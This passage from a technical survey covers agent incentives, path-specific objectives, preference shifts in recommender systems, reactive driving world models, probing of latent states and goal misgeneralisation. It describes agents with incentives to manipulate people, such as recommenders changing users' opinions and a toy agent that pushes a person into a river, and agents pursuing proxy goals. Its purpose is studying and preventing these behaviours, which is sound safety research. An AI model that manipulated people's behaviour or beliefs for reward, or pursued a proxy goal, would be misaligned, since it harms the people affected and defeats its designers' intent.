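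### When an agent has an incentive to control someone

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define precisely when influencing a variable is useful to an agent. They draw the decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows lead from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision $D$ and its utility $U$, the quantity it maximises. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

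$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

for some decision $d$. The symbol $U_{X_d}$ stands for the utility if $X$ behaved as it would under decision $d$ while the agent carried out its actual decision. In the merge with a driver who always brakes for a merging car, the optimal decision is to merge, for a utility of 5. Now let $X$ be the driver's behaviour and $d$ the decision to stay in lane. If the agent merges but the driver behaves as though it had stayed, they crash, and the utility is −100. The two values differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the driver's behaviour.

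Such an incentive is possible if and only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the utility. This criterion sorts the examples of the earlier sections as follows:

| Variable | Can the agent influence it? | Does it affect the reward? | Is a control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | No | Yes | No |
| Traffic light | No | Yes | No |
| Bird at the window | Yes | No | No |
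| Curtain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver who reacts to the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that plans inside a world model can learn to exploit people's reactions only if the model represents those reactions. Keeping an autonomous variable such as a traffic light in the model doesn't create this risk, because the light doesn't react to the agent.

The criterion shows whether the structure permits an incentive, but not how strong the incentive is. It also covers only one decision, so a longer task has to be reduced to a single decision, for example by treating the agent's later behaviour as fixed. An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses "intention" only for the reasons an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over the variable.

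Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions. Posts that stir up strong emotions might make a user's clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, although it still benefits from choosing posts that the user already likes.

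### Responding to people without using them as a means

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise that remedy to tasks with many steps. They call a part of the state *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. Their agent maximises only the effect of its actions that doesn't pass through the delicate part. In simulation, this means computing the return of an action $a$ while the delicate part $Z$ evolves as it would under a default action $\bar a$:

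$$U_{\pi, Z_{\bar a}, a}$$

If staying in lane is the default for the merge, the simulated driver keeps the same speed whatever the agent does. Merging then scores −100, and the agent waits.

In the paper's smallest experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective computes its reward as though the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long path and earns 1 instead of 10.

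That agent still responds to where the person is, but it has no incentive to move them. When Farquhar and colleagues made 10 percent of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path. If the designers had known to include a penalty of 11 for pushing, the ordinary agent would have scored −1 and the deterministic path-specific agent 1.

The original Iso-Dream comes close to this objective, although it was designed for a different purpose. Its policy trains in imagined futures where no action changes $z$, so it never earns reward there by influencing another driver. This parallel is an inference from the two sets of equations, and it is imperfect. Farquhar and colleagues require a default that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy, but Iso-Dream learns its forecast from other drivers' encounters with that policy, so habits such as frequent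 merging affect the traffic it predicts by default. The reaction link in Iso-Dream++ restores the path from the agent's decision through the driver to the reward, which also restores the incentive to influence the driver.

| Where the model puts the other driver | Can the policy respond to the driver? | Can the model predict yielding? | Does training reward influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the policy's input | No | No | No |
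| Action-free branch, as in Iso-Dream | Yes | Only as an average over past encounters | No |
| Action-free branch with a link, as in Iso-Dream++ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action-conditioned part | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The loss from ruling out influence depends on the traffic. In the merge, the reward falls only from 5 to 3 because a gap opens once the car has passed. If the lane is so full that no gap opens, the agent never merges. Human drivers get through such traffic because others make room for them, so a complete ban on influence also rules out ordinary cooperation.

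Ignoring reactions can also be dangerous. Suppose the gap is 40 metres, which gives the agent 10 seconds to speed up. The merge looks safe at the driver's present speed, but some drivers accelerate to close a gap, and an agent that ignores its influence on them doesn't foresee this. A designer could use both forecasts, calculating a plan's benefit with the driver's default behaviour and rejecting any plan that leads to a collision under the predicted reaction. The agent would then not merge into the 12-metre gap, which works only if the driver brakes, or into the 40-metre gap if the driver is likely to speed up.

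Removing the incentive doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues also need the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions not meant to influence it are unlikely to do harm. They tested this with simulated users whose interest in a topic grows whenever the system shows it. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy. Some drift occurred even when the system chose topics at random. Traffic is not very stable in this sense, since an agent can startle a cyclist without any incentive to do so.

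A designer can penalize influence instead of banning it. The braking driver in the example loses 4 metres per second. With a penalty of 0.25 for each metre per second, merging is worth 4 and still beats waiting. With a penalty of 1, merging is worth only 1, so the agent waits. The designer has to quantify how bad the influence is, which is feasible for lost speed but much harder for beliefs.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues train a model of how users' preferences change. Before a recommender is deployed, they use this model to estimate the shifts it would cause, and they penalise departures from shifts they define as safe. In their simulations, the penalised systems stayed much closer to the safe shifts. The approach depends on the designers' definition of "safe" and on a model of how users choose.

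The person's standard of judgement may also change, which is a deeper difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), also by Carroll and colleagues, describes decision problems in which the AI system can influence the human's reward function. The same outcome may then be good by the person's earlier standard and bad by the later one. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment for such problems. Each may either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

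### Recent driving models with reactive traffic

Several driving models from 2025 and 2026 explicitly simulate how other road users respond. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem as the merge example, since a lane change may be safe if the neighbouring car yields and dangerous if it doesn't. The model receives past video and a planned path for the agent's car. One module predicts the positions and velocities of the surrounding vehicles over the whole period, and a video generator then produces future video that matches those predictions. The first module learns directly from recorded trajectories, so the model doesn't have to infer reactions from pixels alone.

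ReactDrive predicted the positions of other vehicles with an average error of 1.03 on the Waymo driving data, compared with 1.14 for Cosmos3, the next-best model. On the nuPlan data, the error was 0.73 compared with 0.98. Human judges who compared pairs of videos preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96.0 percent of 623 comparisons with five other models. A planner trained partly on ReactDrive's videos scored 85.1 on a driving benchmark, compared with 83.8 for one trained with videos from Cosmos3.

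This is good evidence of better prediction, but weaker evidence about merging. Recordings contain the other driver's response only to what the agent's car actually did, so the position error doesn't measure the model's accuracy on manoeuvres that nobody tried. The human judges rated how plausible a reaction looked, not whether a real driver would have reacted that way. ReactDrive also predicts only one set of trajectories for each planned path, which doesn't show whether the chance of braking is above or below the 98 percent on which the decision to merge depends.

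Other work focuses on the simulated traffic used to train or test planners. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces rule-based cars, which only adjust their speed within a lane, with learned ones. At one junction, a rule-based car always forced its way through, while its learned counterpart yielded. *AutoWorld* (2026) describes a simulator whose cars must respond to a separately trained or programmed planner. With a rule-based planner, the planner's car collided with other cars at a rate of 10.48, compared with 34.51 in a rival simulator, Nexus. With a learned planner, the rates were 13.05 and 38.29.

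A low collision rate is desirable in a simulator, but it doesn't prove that the simulated drivers are realistic. If they always yielded, there would be even fewer collisions, and an agent trained there would learn to push in. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) addresses another gap in existing models, which don't represent how drivers use signal lights to communicate their intentions. Its simulated cars first imitate recorded driving, then train further in scenes where each side reacts to the other. A model that represented headlight flashes could avoid the mistake in the merge example.

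Direct tests on real people are rare. Jiang and Wang examined 113 works on models of other agents, published between 1999 and 2026. Only nine measured, in their main evaluation, how a real person responded to an action that the system or the experimenter had selected. Only two of those nine also compared that response with a valid forecast. One of the two studied learners in a tutoring system, and the other studied people's trust in a robot. Jiang and Wang caution that their search was incomplete and that these counts describe only their sample.

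They propose an experiment for negotiation that would also work for merging. The researchers choose at random between two safe manoeuvres, such as signalling for one second or for three before moving into a wide gap. Beforehand, the model predicts how likely the driver is to make room after each one. The researchers compare its errors with those of two simpler predictors, one that ignores which manoeuvre the agent makes and one that uses only the manoeuvre. If the model isn't more accurate than the predictor that ignores the manoeuvre, the experiment gives no evidence that it has learned how drivers respond to the agent, and a planner shouldn't rely on them to yield.

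## Checking which variable ended up in which part

A model can accurately predict what another driver will do, but the policy can't use that information if the model stores it in a part the policy never receives. A part's name, such as "reward-relevant", describes what the part is meant to hold, and training may have put something else there. The most direct check is to compare each part with the true state of the environment, which is usually available only in a simulator.

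### Recovering the true variables

The tester records the true variables alongside the latent state and fits a regression for every pair of variable and part. The score is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average. On new data it can fall below 0.

The regression has to run in both directions. Suppose a part stores a robot's position and the pattern of the wallpaper. Predicting the position from the part gives a perfect score of 1. Predicting the part from the position gives a much lower score, because the position can't be used to predict the wallpaper.

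Liu and colleagues ran both regressions on 100,000 synthetic data points. Random neural networks turned eight hidden numbers, two for each of IFactor's four blocks, into observations and rewards. Matching blocks scored 0.984 on average in one direction and 0.985 in the other, and no mismatched pair scored above 0.25. A Denoised MDP averaged 0.34 and 0.37, but this comparison is harsh because the blocks in these data influence one another, and a Denoised MDP that correctly grouped them in $x$ would still score badly.

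On images of the cartpole with distractors, IFactor's averages fell to 0.80 and 0.86. The individual scores are more informative. This table shows how well each block predicts each true variable:

| True variable | Controlled, reward-relevant block | Uncontrolled, reward-relevant block | Controlled, irrelevant block | Uncontrolled, irrelevant block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the cart | 0.91 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
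| Angle of the pole | 0.28 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| Green light | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Distractor cartpole | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

The policy receives the first two blocks, and neither contains any measurable information about the distractor. But the last block, which is supposed to hold only noise, predicts the pole's angle with a score of 0.47. The distractor cartpole moves at random, so it can't be the source of this information. The leak does little harm here, since the policy can get the angle from its own input. A tester who ran only the reverse regression, predicting the noise block from the angle, would get a score of just 0.12 and conclude that the block was nearly clean.

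Scores between the cart and the pole are harder to interpret because the two move together. A block that stored only the cart would still predict the pole to some extent. A recovery score can't distinguish this correlation from real mixing unless the recordings include cases where one variable changes without the other.

The training data also affect recovery. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) found that a model could recover the true state of the Reacher arm if the data covered the arm's poses evenly, but not if the data came from a policy pursuing a goal. High scores on broad test data therefore don't show that a model trained on an expert's recordings will recover the state.

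### Varying one part and decoding the image

A tester without access to the true variables can encode an image, change the numbers in one part while holding the others fixed, and decode the result. This is called a *latent traversal*. In the cartpole experiment described earlier, the pole swung while the cart stayed still, even though the two move together in the recordings.

In RoboDesk, the traversal showed that IFactor had put the greenness of the television picture into a reward-irrelevant block, even though the agent's reward depends on it. Liu and colleagues explain that the arm turns the screen green by pressing the button. Given the states of the arm and the button, the greenness adds no information about the reward, so it meets their statistical test for irrelevance. They take this as confirmation that the policy's input is minimal.

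However, the greenness directly affects the reward, so it is relevant by the paper's graph definition. The graph and the statistical test give different results because the button determines the greenness almost completely, which violates the assumption that the data show every dependence in the graph. The policy's input then contains the button press but not the result the press is meant to achieve. If the button stopped working, this input might not reveal it.

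A traversal can also miss information. If two parts both contain the pole's angle, the decoder may use only one of them, so changing the other has no visible effect. In the cartpole traversal, for example, the noise block appeared to represent only the distractor, but the regression recovered much of the real pole's angle from it.

Training a new decoder on one part alone avoids this problem, because the decoder has to use whatever that part contains. Liu and colleagues did this for five combinations of blocks in the DeepMind tasks. Decoders trained on the reward-irrelevant blocks failed to reproduce the agent's movement in Reacher and Cheetah. Someone still has to judge the pictures by eye, and a small object such as a distant traffic light covers so few pixels that a decoder may omit it even when the part contains its colour.

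### Changing only the background

A traversal changes the latent state and shows how the image changes. The reverse test changes one thing in the scene and measures how much each part of the latent state changes. Jha and colleagues ran this test on CausalDreamer with two tasks, Cup Catch and Finger Turn. They rendered each episode twice, from the same starting state and with the same actions, so the object positions and rewards were identical and only the background differed. They did this for ten seeds of 96 steps each.

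| | Cup Catch | Finger Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the change in CausalDreamer's reward-irrelevant groups | 79% | 74% |
| Share in its reward-relevant groups | 21% | 26% |
| Share in the half of the unsplit representation corresponding to the irrelevant groups | 44% | 46% |

Each pair of groups makes up half of the representation, so a model that didn't separate variables by relevance would divide the change about equally between the pairs, as the unsplit model does. The split evidently moved most of the background out of the reward-relevant groups, but between a fifth and a quarter of the change still occurred in them.

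These shares don't show how large the changes are. If the new background changes the whole representation a lot, 21 percent of that change could be larger than the effect of moving the ball in Cup Catch. A model could also score 100 percent by storing nothing in its reward-relevant groups. Jha and colleagues didn't run the second experiment needed to rule this out, which would move something the reward depends on.

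### Probing for content in the wrong part

Researchers can check for a particular piece of misplaced information with a probe, a small network trained to predict a variable from the latent state. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which compares several kinds of model, trains a separate probe for each variable. It uses both linear and nonlinear probes, since a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. For a model that encodes a short stretch of video, one probe receives three consecutive latent states. The paper also trains a control probe on randomly shuffled targets to measure the error when the targets have no relationship to the latent states.

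CF-JEPA did better on PushT with distractors than without them. Byrd and colleagues suggested that without distractors, some information about the task ends up in the uncontrollable part, and they used probes to test this. Consistent with this explanation, the controllable part contained more information about the block when distractors were present, with $R^2$ higher by 0.07 for the block's angle and 0.1 for its position. The model trained with distractors also kept its success rate of 0.87 in plain scenes, so its advantage came from training and not from the test images.

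These results fit the explanation but don't confirm it, because Byrd and colleagues report probes of only the controllable part. If information about the block moved to the uncontrollable part, that part should contain more of it in the model trained without distractors, which a probe could test. If it doesn't contain more, that model may have encoded the block less well everywhere.

They also trained decoders on the frozen encoders for Reacher. Decoding CF-JEPA's controllable part produced a clear image of the arm, while decoding the uncontrollable part produced only a blur. Decoders for the two rival models, LeWM and SMWM, did not reproduce the arm at all, even though the test images contained no distractors.

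A related measurement is the participation ratio. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the latent states along each of their principal directions. Then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If the variance is equal along ten directions and zero along the rest, the ratio is 10. If a single direction accounts for all of it, the ratio is 1. Byrd and colleagues computed it from 256 random Reacher frames:

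| Training images | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.2 | 3.71 | 42.3 |
| Two distractors | 2.24 | 1.0 | 12.9 |

The lower row matches the control results, since only CF-JEPA remained usable with distractors. In the upper row, which covers the plain trials, SMWM did slightly better than CF-JEPA even though its ratio was less than a tenth as high, so the ratio means little by itself. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) cautions that a high ratio can include irrelevant variation and that a low one doesn't prove complete collapse. The ratio can warn of a collapse, but it doesn't show which variables survived.

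### Reading a probe's result

A probe can fail to find a variable for reasons unrelated to how the model splits the state. Subramanian trained models on a simulation of soft objects and found that probes could hardly identify an object's stiffness. The probes did no better on full-resolution images or on the simulator's own record of positions and velocities. The recorded movements contained too little information about stiffness, so the encoder hadn't caused the failure. A tester should therefore run the same probe on the images before concluding that the model dropped a variable.

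*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) describes a case where the encoder did leave information out. The images contained four task variables and a more prominent distractor, and a linear probe recovered the variables from the images with an $R^2$ of about 0.85. When a DreamerV3-style model learned to predict a single value based on these variables, probes of its code recovered them with an $R^2$ of only 0.10. When it learned to predict all four, the $R^2$ rose to 0.765. Reward is also a single number, so a model that learns to predict it may leave out much of what a later task needs. Vakalis notes, however, that a more complicated reward can depend on several variables in different ways.

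In models with a memory and a code, the tester has to probe both. Vakalis found that when the prediction network could use either one, it could get the relevant information from the memory while the code filled up with information about the distractor. Even if every probe fails, the relevant information may still be there in a form that the probes can't detect.

Conversely, a successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the agent uses it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four working variants of LeWM on PushT. Their probe scores differed by less than 0.03, while their success rates ranged from 49 to 93 percent. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduced LeWM, reports a similar result on TwoRoom, where LeWM matched or beat a competing method on every probe but planned worse.

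Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by removing it and seeing what changes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) did this with models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the directions that the probes had found changed the models' behaviour about as little as removing random ones. These are not world models, but the same test would work on a policy's input.

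### Moving only the person or the signal

Most published checks on split models show that noise stays out of the policy's input. Fewer show that the input keeps the variables the goal depends on, and those mostly concern things the agent moves, such as its own arm, the pole or the block it pushes. IFactor's test on synthetic data is an exception, since the group of uncontrolled, reward-relevant variables scored 1.00 in both directions. But those variables were random numbers rather than something like a pedestrian or a traffic light.

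The missing test is simple to describe. The tester pauses a simulation, makes a copy, and changes one thing in the copy, for example by moving a pedestrian from the pavement into the robot's path. The robot, the lighting and everything else stay the same. The encoder then processes both versions. For each part $k$ of the latent state, the tester computes

$$D_k = \frac{\lVert z^k_{\text{moved}} - z^k_{\text{original}} \rVert^2}{\text{total variance of } z^k}$$

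Dividing the change in a part by that part's usual variance gives the measurement a scale, which the shares in the background test lacked. A second copy of the image with different wallpaper provides a comparison. In a good split, moving the person changes the policy's input much more than changing the wallpaper does. Some encoders produce a partly random latent state, so two encodings of the same image will differ. The tester should therefore compare average encodings.

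Subramanian provides a template for this test, although he changed the agent's action rather than another person. He copied the full simulator state, applied a different action, and followed the difference through the objects' positions, the image, the encoding and the model's prediction. In 41.5 percent of the pairs, the objects had moved but the images one step later were identical, so no encoder could have told them apart. In the 579 pairs with the most visible differences, the model's prediction changed far less than the encoding of the true outcome, with median ratios of 0.005 and 0.022 in two training runs. Shifting the encoded state by an equivalent amount changed the prediction 190 and 53 times as much as changing the action, so the predictor was able to respond to changes in its input but responded little to the action.

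For a pedestrian, the point at which the difference disappears would suggest where the fault lies:

| Last place where the difference appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The simulator | The camera can't show it at this resolution or from this angle |
| The image | The encoder drops it |
| A part that the policy doesn't receive | The split has misplaced it |
| The policy's input | The policy ignores it, or the same action is best in both versions |

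The tester should choose scenes with different best actions, such as one with a clear path and one with a blocked path, to make the last row informative.

Kim recommends testing world models with interventions that include altered objects and hidden-state changes. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) comes close to the missing test. It changes the velocity of one of two simulated discs inside the model's latent state and compares the predicted motion with the simulator's after the same change. But the model receives noisy numbers instead of images, and there is no policy whose input could omit a disc.

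A model with a memory may need several frames to register that a pedestrian has moved, so the tester should run the two versions side by side for a few steps before comparing them. With a traffic light, the tester has to compare them while the car is still approaching. As the earlier calculation showed, a Denoised MDP may copy the light into the policy's input only after the car has entered the junction. Such a model would pass a test in the middle of the junction, although its policy never receives the colour in time to stop.

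## What dropping or keeping a variable does to the learned goal

If moving a pedestrian doesn't change the policy's input, the policy has to treat the two scenes alike. This limits which goals it can pursue, and the limit may not show up in the training scores.

### Situations the policy cannot tell apart

Let $\phi(s)$ be the part of the state $s$ that the policy receives. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ only in a variable that the filter drops, then $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, and the policy chooses each action with the same probability in both. If the intended goal requires turning left in $s_1$ and right in $s_2$, no policy with this input can reliably do both, even with a better reward function or longer training.

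For a single choice, the best such a policy can do is to take the action with the highest average value over the situations it confuses:

$$\max_a \sum_i P(s_i \mid \phi)\, Q(s_i, a) \;\leq\; \sum_i P(s_i \mid \phi)\, \max_a Q(s_i, a)$$

The right side is the value of a policy with access to the full state. The two sides are equal if the same action is best in all the situations the agent can't tell apart, which is why an agent rewarded for sunlight can ignore the weather.

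A policy can't respond to a dropped variable unless that variable affects the rest of its input. A robot that can't see a closed door may still detect that its wheels have stopped and act differently from then on. But it will only have learned a useful response if closed doors also stopped it in training.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a quantitative version of the argument. An agent bets on whether some event will follow a fixed sequence of actions, and its bets depend on its history only through its memory. Suppose two histories leave the same memory, but the event has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ after one and at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ after the other. Let $q$ be the share of tests that involve such a pair. Then the agent loses, on average, at least this fraction of the best achievable success rate:

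$$q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $q = 1$, the loss is at least 44 percent. An agent that always bets on the event wins 90 percent of the time after one history and 10 percent after the other, or 50 percent on average. An agent that could tell the histories apart would win 90 percent of the time after either one. Nayebi considers histories that end in the same observation, but the inequality only requires that the agent's memory be the same after both. It therefore also applies when a filter removes a visible difference between the histories.

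Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its tasks never test. If the dropped variable had the same value $y_0$ throughout training, the training tasks never tested it. Any policy $\pi(a \mid x, y)$ that takes the variable as input can then be replaced by $\pi(a \mid x, y_0)$, which doesn't need that input and behaves identically in every training episode. The best possible training return is therefore the same with and without the variable. A designer who compares two filters by their training returns will find no difference, or may even prefer the one that drops the variable because a smaller input is easier to learn from.

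### A delivery to a person who is always at the desk

Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel to a particular person in an office. It has time for one trip, and it earns a reward of 1 if the person receives the parcel and 0 otherwise. In training, the person is always at their desk. In use, they are at their desk 60 percent of the time and in the meeting room the other 40 percent.

| Policy | Success in training, person always at the desk | Success in training, person elsewhere in 10% of episodes | Success in use, person elsewhere in 40% |
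|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the person, goes to the desk | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Sees the person, goes to the desk | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Sees the person, goes to the person | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The success rate of the robot that can't see the person falls from 100 to 60 percent. This is the most it can achieve, because always going to the meeting room would succeed only 40 percent of the time, and any random mixture of the two destinations would fall in between. Its behaviour fits the goal "go to the desk", but it fails because its input leaves out the person, so even a hand-written policy couldn't make it reliably go to them.

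Keeping the person in the input allows the policy to learn the intended goal but doesn't ensure that it will. "Go to the desk" and "go to the person" earn the same return in training, as do many other policies. When the person is at the desk, the scene matches training, so any policy that always succeeded in training succeeds again. When the person is in the meeting room, the policy might find them every time, never, or only if they are visible from the corridor. The success rate in use can therefore be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent.

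Now suppose the person is away from the desk in 10 percent of the training episodes. A robot that can't see the person can succeed in at most 90 percent of episodes, however long it trains. The designers might investigate the remaining 10 percent or attribute them to ordinary failures. For a robot that can see the person, going to them now gets more reward than going to the desk, so the data favour the intended goal.

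How much this helps depends on how close training comes to the best possible return. Suppose the final policy falls short of it by at most $\varepsilon$, and the episodes with the person elsewhere look the same in use as in training. In the worst case, all the failures occur in those episodes, which are four times as common in use, so the success rate in use is at least $1 - 4\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1. A policy within 2 points of the optimum would deliver at least 92 percent of the parcels, but training that stops 10 points short could still produce the policy that always goes to the desk. If the person were elsewhere in only 1 percent of training episodes, a shortfall of 1 point would be enough to allow that policy.

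Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's reward. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, some policy whose training return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. They assume that the policy observes the whole situation, so the theorem applies to the robot that sees the person. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how likely this is, because it doesn't model which of several nearly equal policies a network tends to learn. In their maze experiments, agents stopped following the proxy when $\alpha$ was about 10 percent in two tasks and 1 percent in a third, so the 10 percent in the delivery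 example may be barely enough to stop the robot from following the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study training that concentrates on situations where the agent has the most regret, meaning its return falls furthest short of the best possible. For a robot that sees the person but goes to the desk, such training would select episodes with the person in the meeting room. It does much less for a robot that can't see the person, because the training could put the person in whichever place the robot visits less often. The best success rate that robot can guarantee is 50 percent, by choosing between the two places at random. Their guarantee for partially observable environments therefore allows for the regret that no fixed policy can avoid.

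### How a reward filter can make the same mistake

A controllability filter drops the person because the robot doesn't determine where they are. A reward filter should keep them, since the reward depends on their location. But the filter learns what is relevant from the training data, and in the first set of episodes the person's location never changes, so it can't learn from those episodes that the location affects the reward.

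The location therefore fails the test in Liu and colleagues' Proposition 1, which checks whether a variable still carries information about the return. Strictly, the proposition doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every dependence in the causal graph shows up in the data. The designers would see no sign during training that this assumption is false. TIA has the same weakness, because neither of its reward terms responds to a constant.

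The latent state may not represent the person at all. If every training image shows them at the desk, the decoder can learn to draw them there without any information about them. The encoder might then fail to encode the fact that the chair is empty when they leave. Hansen and Wang observed a similar failure in their video model, which redrew unfamiliar mazes with the walls of familiar ones.

Some variation in the person's location may not be enough either, if the robot always behaves the same way. Suppose the person is elsewhere in 10 percent of episodes, but the robot goes to the desk every time. The reward is then 1 if the person is at the desk and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on their location. A Denoised MDP can fit this exactly with its separate reward term for the autonomous part of the state, which its policy doesn't take as input. The recordings also need trips to the meeting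 room, some with the person there and some without. The reward then depends on the robot's destination and the person's location together, as it did at the traffic light, and no additive model can fit it.

A variable that changes can also fail the reward test if another variable always predicts its effect. For example, IFactor left the greenness of the RoboDesk television out of the policy's input because the pressed button already predicted the reward.

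Liu and colleagues didn't test a broken button, so what would happen with one is an inference. Suppose the connection between the button and the television fails. The arm presses the button, but the picture stays as it was. If the policy's input contains the arm and the button but not the greenness, it is the same as after a successful press. The agent therefore acts as though it had succeeded and doesn't look for another way to turn the screen green, even if another block of the latent state correctly records that the screen hasn't changed. The reward predictor has the same input, so it would predict the full reward. An observer would conclude that the agent's goal was to press the button, although part of its training reward was for the green picture. (The reward also pays for the press itself, so part of the prediction would still be right.)

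If the recordings included some failed presses, the greenness would carry information about the reward that the button doesn't, and it would pass the test of Proposition 1.

### What an agent must learn to cope with many changes

The empty desk and the broken button are single changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under a very large set of changes must have learned a causal model of the variables that affect its utility, directly or through other variables.

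The task is represented as a causal influence diagram with one decision, one utility and any number of other variables. A *local intervention* on a variable replaces its value $v$ with $f(v)$, regardless of the other variables. For example, it might fix the variable at one value or move an object by a set distance. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions with given probabilities. Theorem 1 states that anyone who knows an optimal policy for every mixture can work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect utility.

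The delivery robot illustrates how a policy can reveal a probability. Suppose the robot can't see the person but knows the probability $q$ that they are following their usual pattern, which puts them at the desk 60 percent of the time. Otherwise, they are always in the meeting room. Going to the desk succeeds with probability $0.6q$, and going to the meeting room succeeds with probability $1 - 0.6q$. These are equal at $q = 5/6$, so an optimal robot switches from the meeting room to the desk as $q$ rises past that point. An observer who finds the switching point can calculate the 60 percent from it. A robot that wrongly assumed 80 percent would switch at $q = 0.625$ and choose the worse destination for every $q$ between 0.625 and $5/6$.

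The same reasoning applies to whatever determines the person's location, such as their calendar, and to its causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the theorem this way, working backwards from the utility through the graph.

Theorem 2 covers agents that are only nearly optimal. Their policies reveal an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Theorem 3 is the converse: an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

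The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, although Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities. The graph must include all common causes, and whoever reconstructs the model must know the utility function. The agent is also assumed to know which change has occurred. Agents that must find this out themselves have a harder task, so the theorem applies to them too.

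Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision doesn't affect the environment variables on which utility depends. Choosing a destination satisfies this assumption if the person ignores the robot, but merging in front of another driver doesn't. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment. The reconstruction algorithm in an earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), requires prior knowledge that includes how the decision changes the variables it directly affects. That may be the hardest part for a robot among people to learn.

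Finally, the theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which a variable affects utility but not which decision is best. One example is the weather that adds the same bonus to every action, so the theorem doesn't contradict the result that an agent can drop the weather. Such cases are vanishingly rare in the mathematical sense, but they may be common in practice because designers often write rewards as exact sums.

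The theorem implies that if a filter removes the person from the world model entirely, the model can't support good decisions under every change in the person's habits. It doesn't imply that the policy must see the person. The robot in the calculation switched destinations correctly because it knew the mixture, but in ordinary use it would deliver only 60 percent of the parcels. Regret compares an agent with the best policy for the same input, so it doesn't include what the agent loses because its input is poor.

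The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, and recordings with the person always at the desk don't show what happens when they leave. A causal model also doesn't determine the agent's goal. By Theorem 3, the same model supports good policies for any utility that depends on its variables, including both "go to the desk" and "go to the person". The theorem about robust agents measures regret by the intended utility, so an agent that meets its conditions already pursues the intended goal well. Designers therefore can't use it to find out whether their agent has learned that goal.

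Less demanding tasks require less knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which presents a related theorem, shows that an optimal agent concerned only with immediate outcomes doesn't need to learn the environment's transition probabilities.

### Dropping variables also removes shortcuts

The argument from indistinguishable situations also supports filtering, because a policy can't pursue a proxy goal that depends on information missing from its input. For example, an agent whose input omits the colour of cords can't learn to look for white ones.

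Suppose the person now moves around the office during training but always carries a red bag. In use, they leave the bag somewhere else 40 percent of the time. If the robot sees both, "go to the bag" and "go to the person" work equally well in training, and the robot's success rate in use could again be as low as 60 percent. If the filter drops the bag and keeps the person, the robot has to find the person to succeed in training. If it learns to do this reliably, it should also succeed when the bag is elsewhere.

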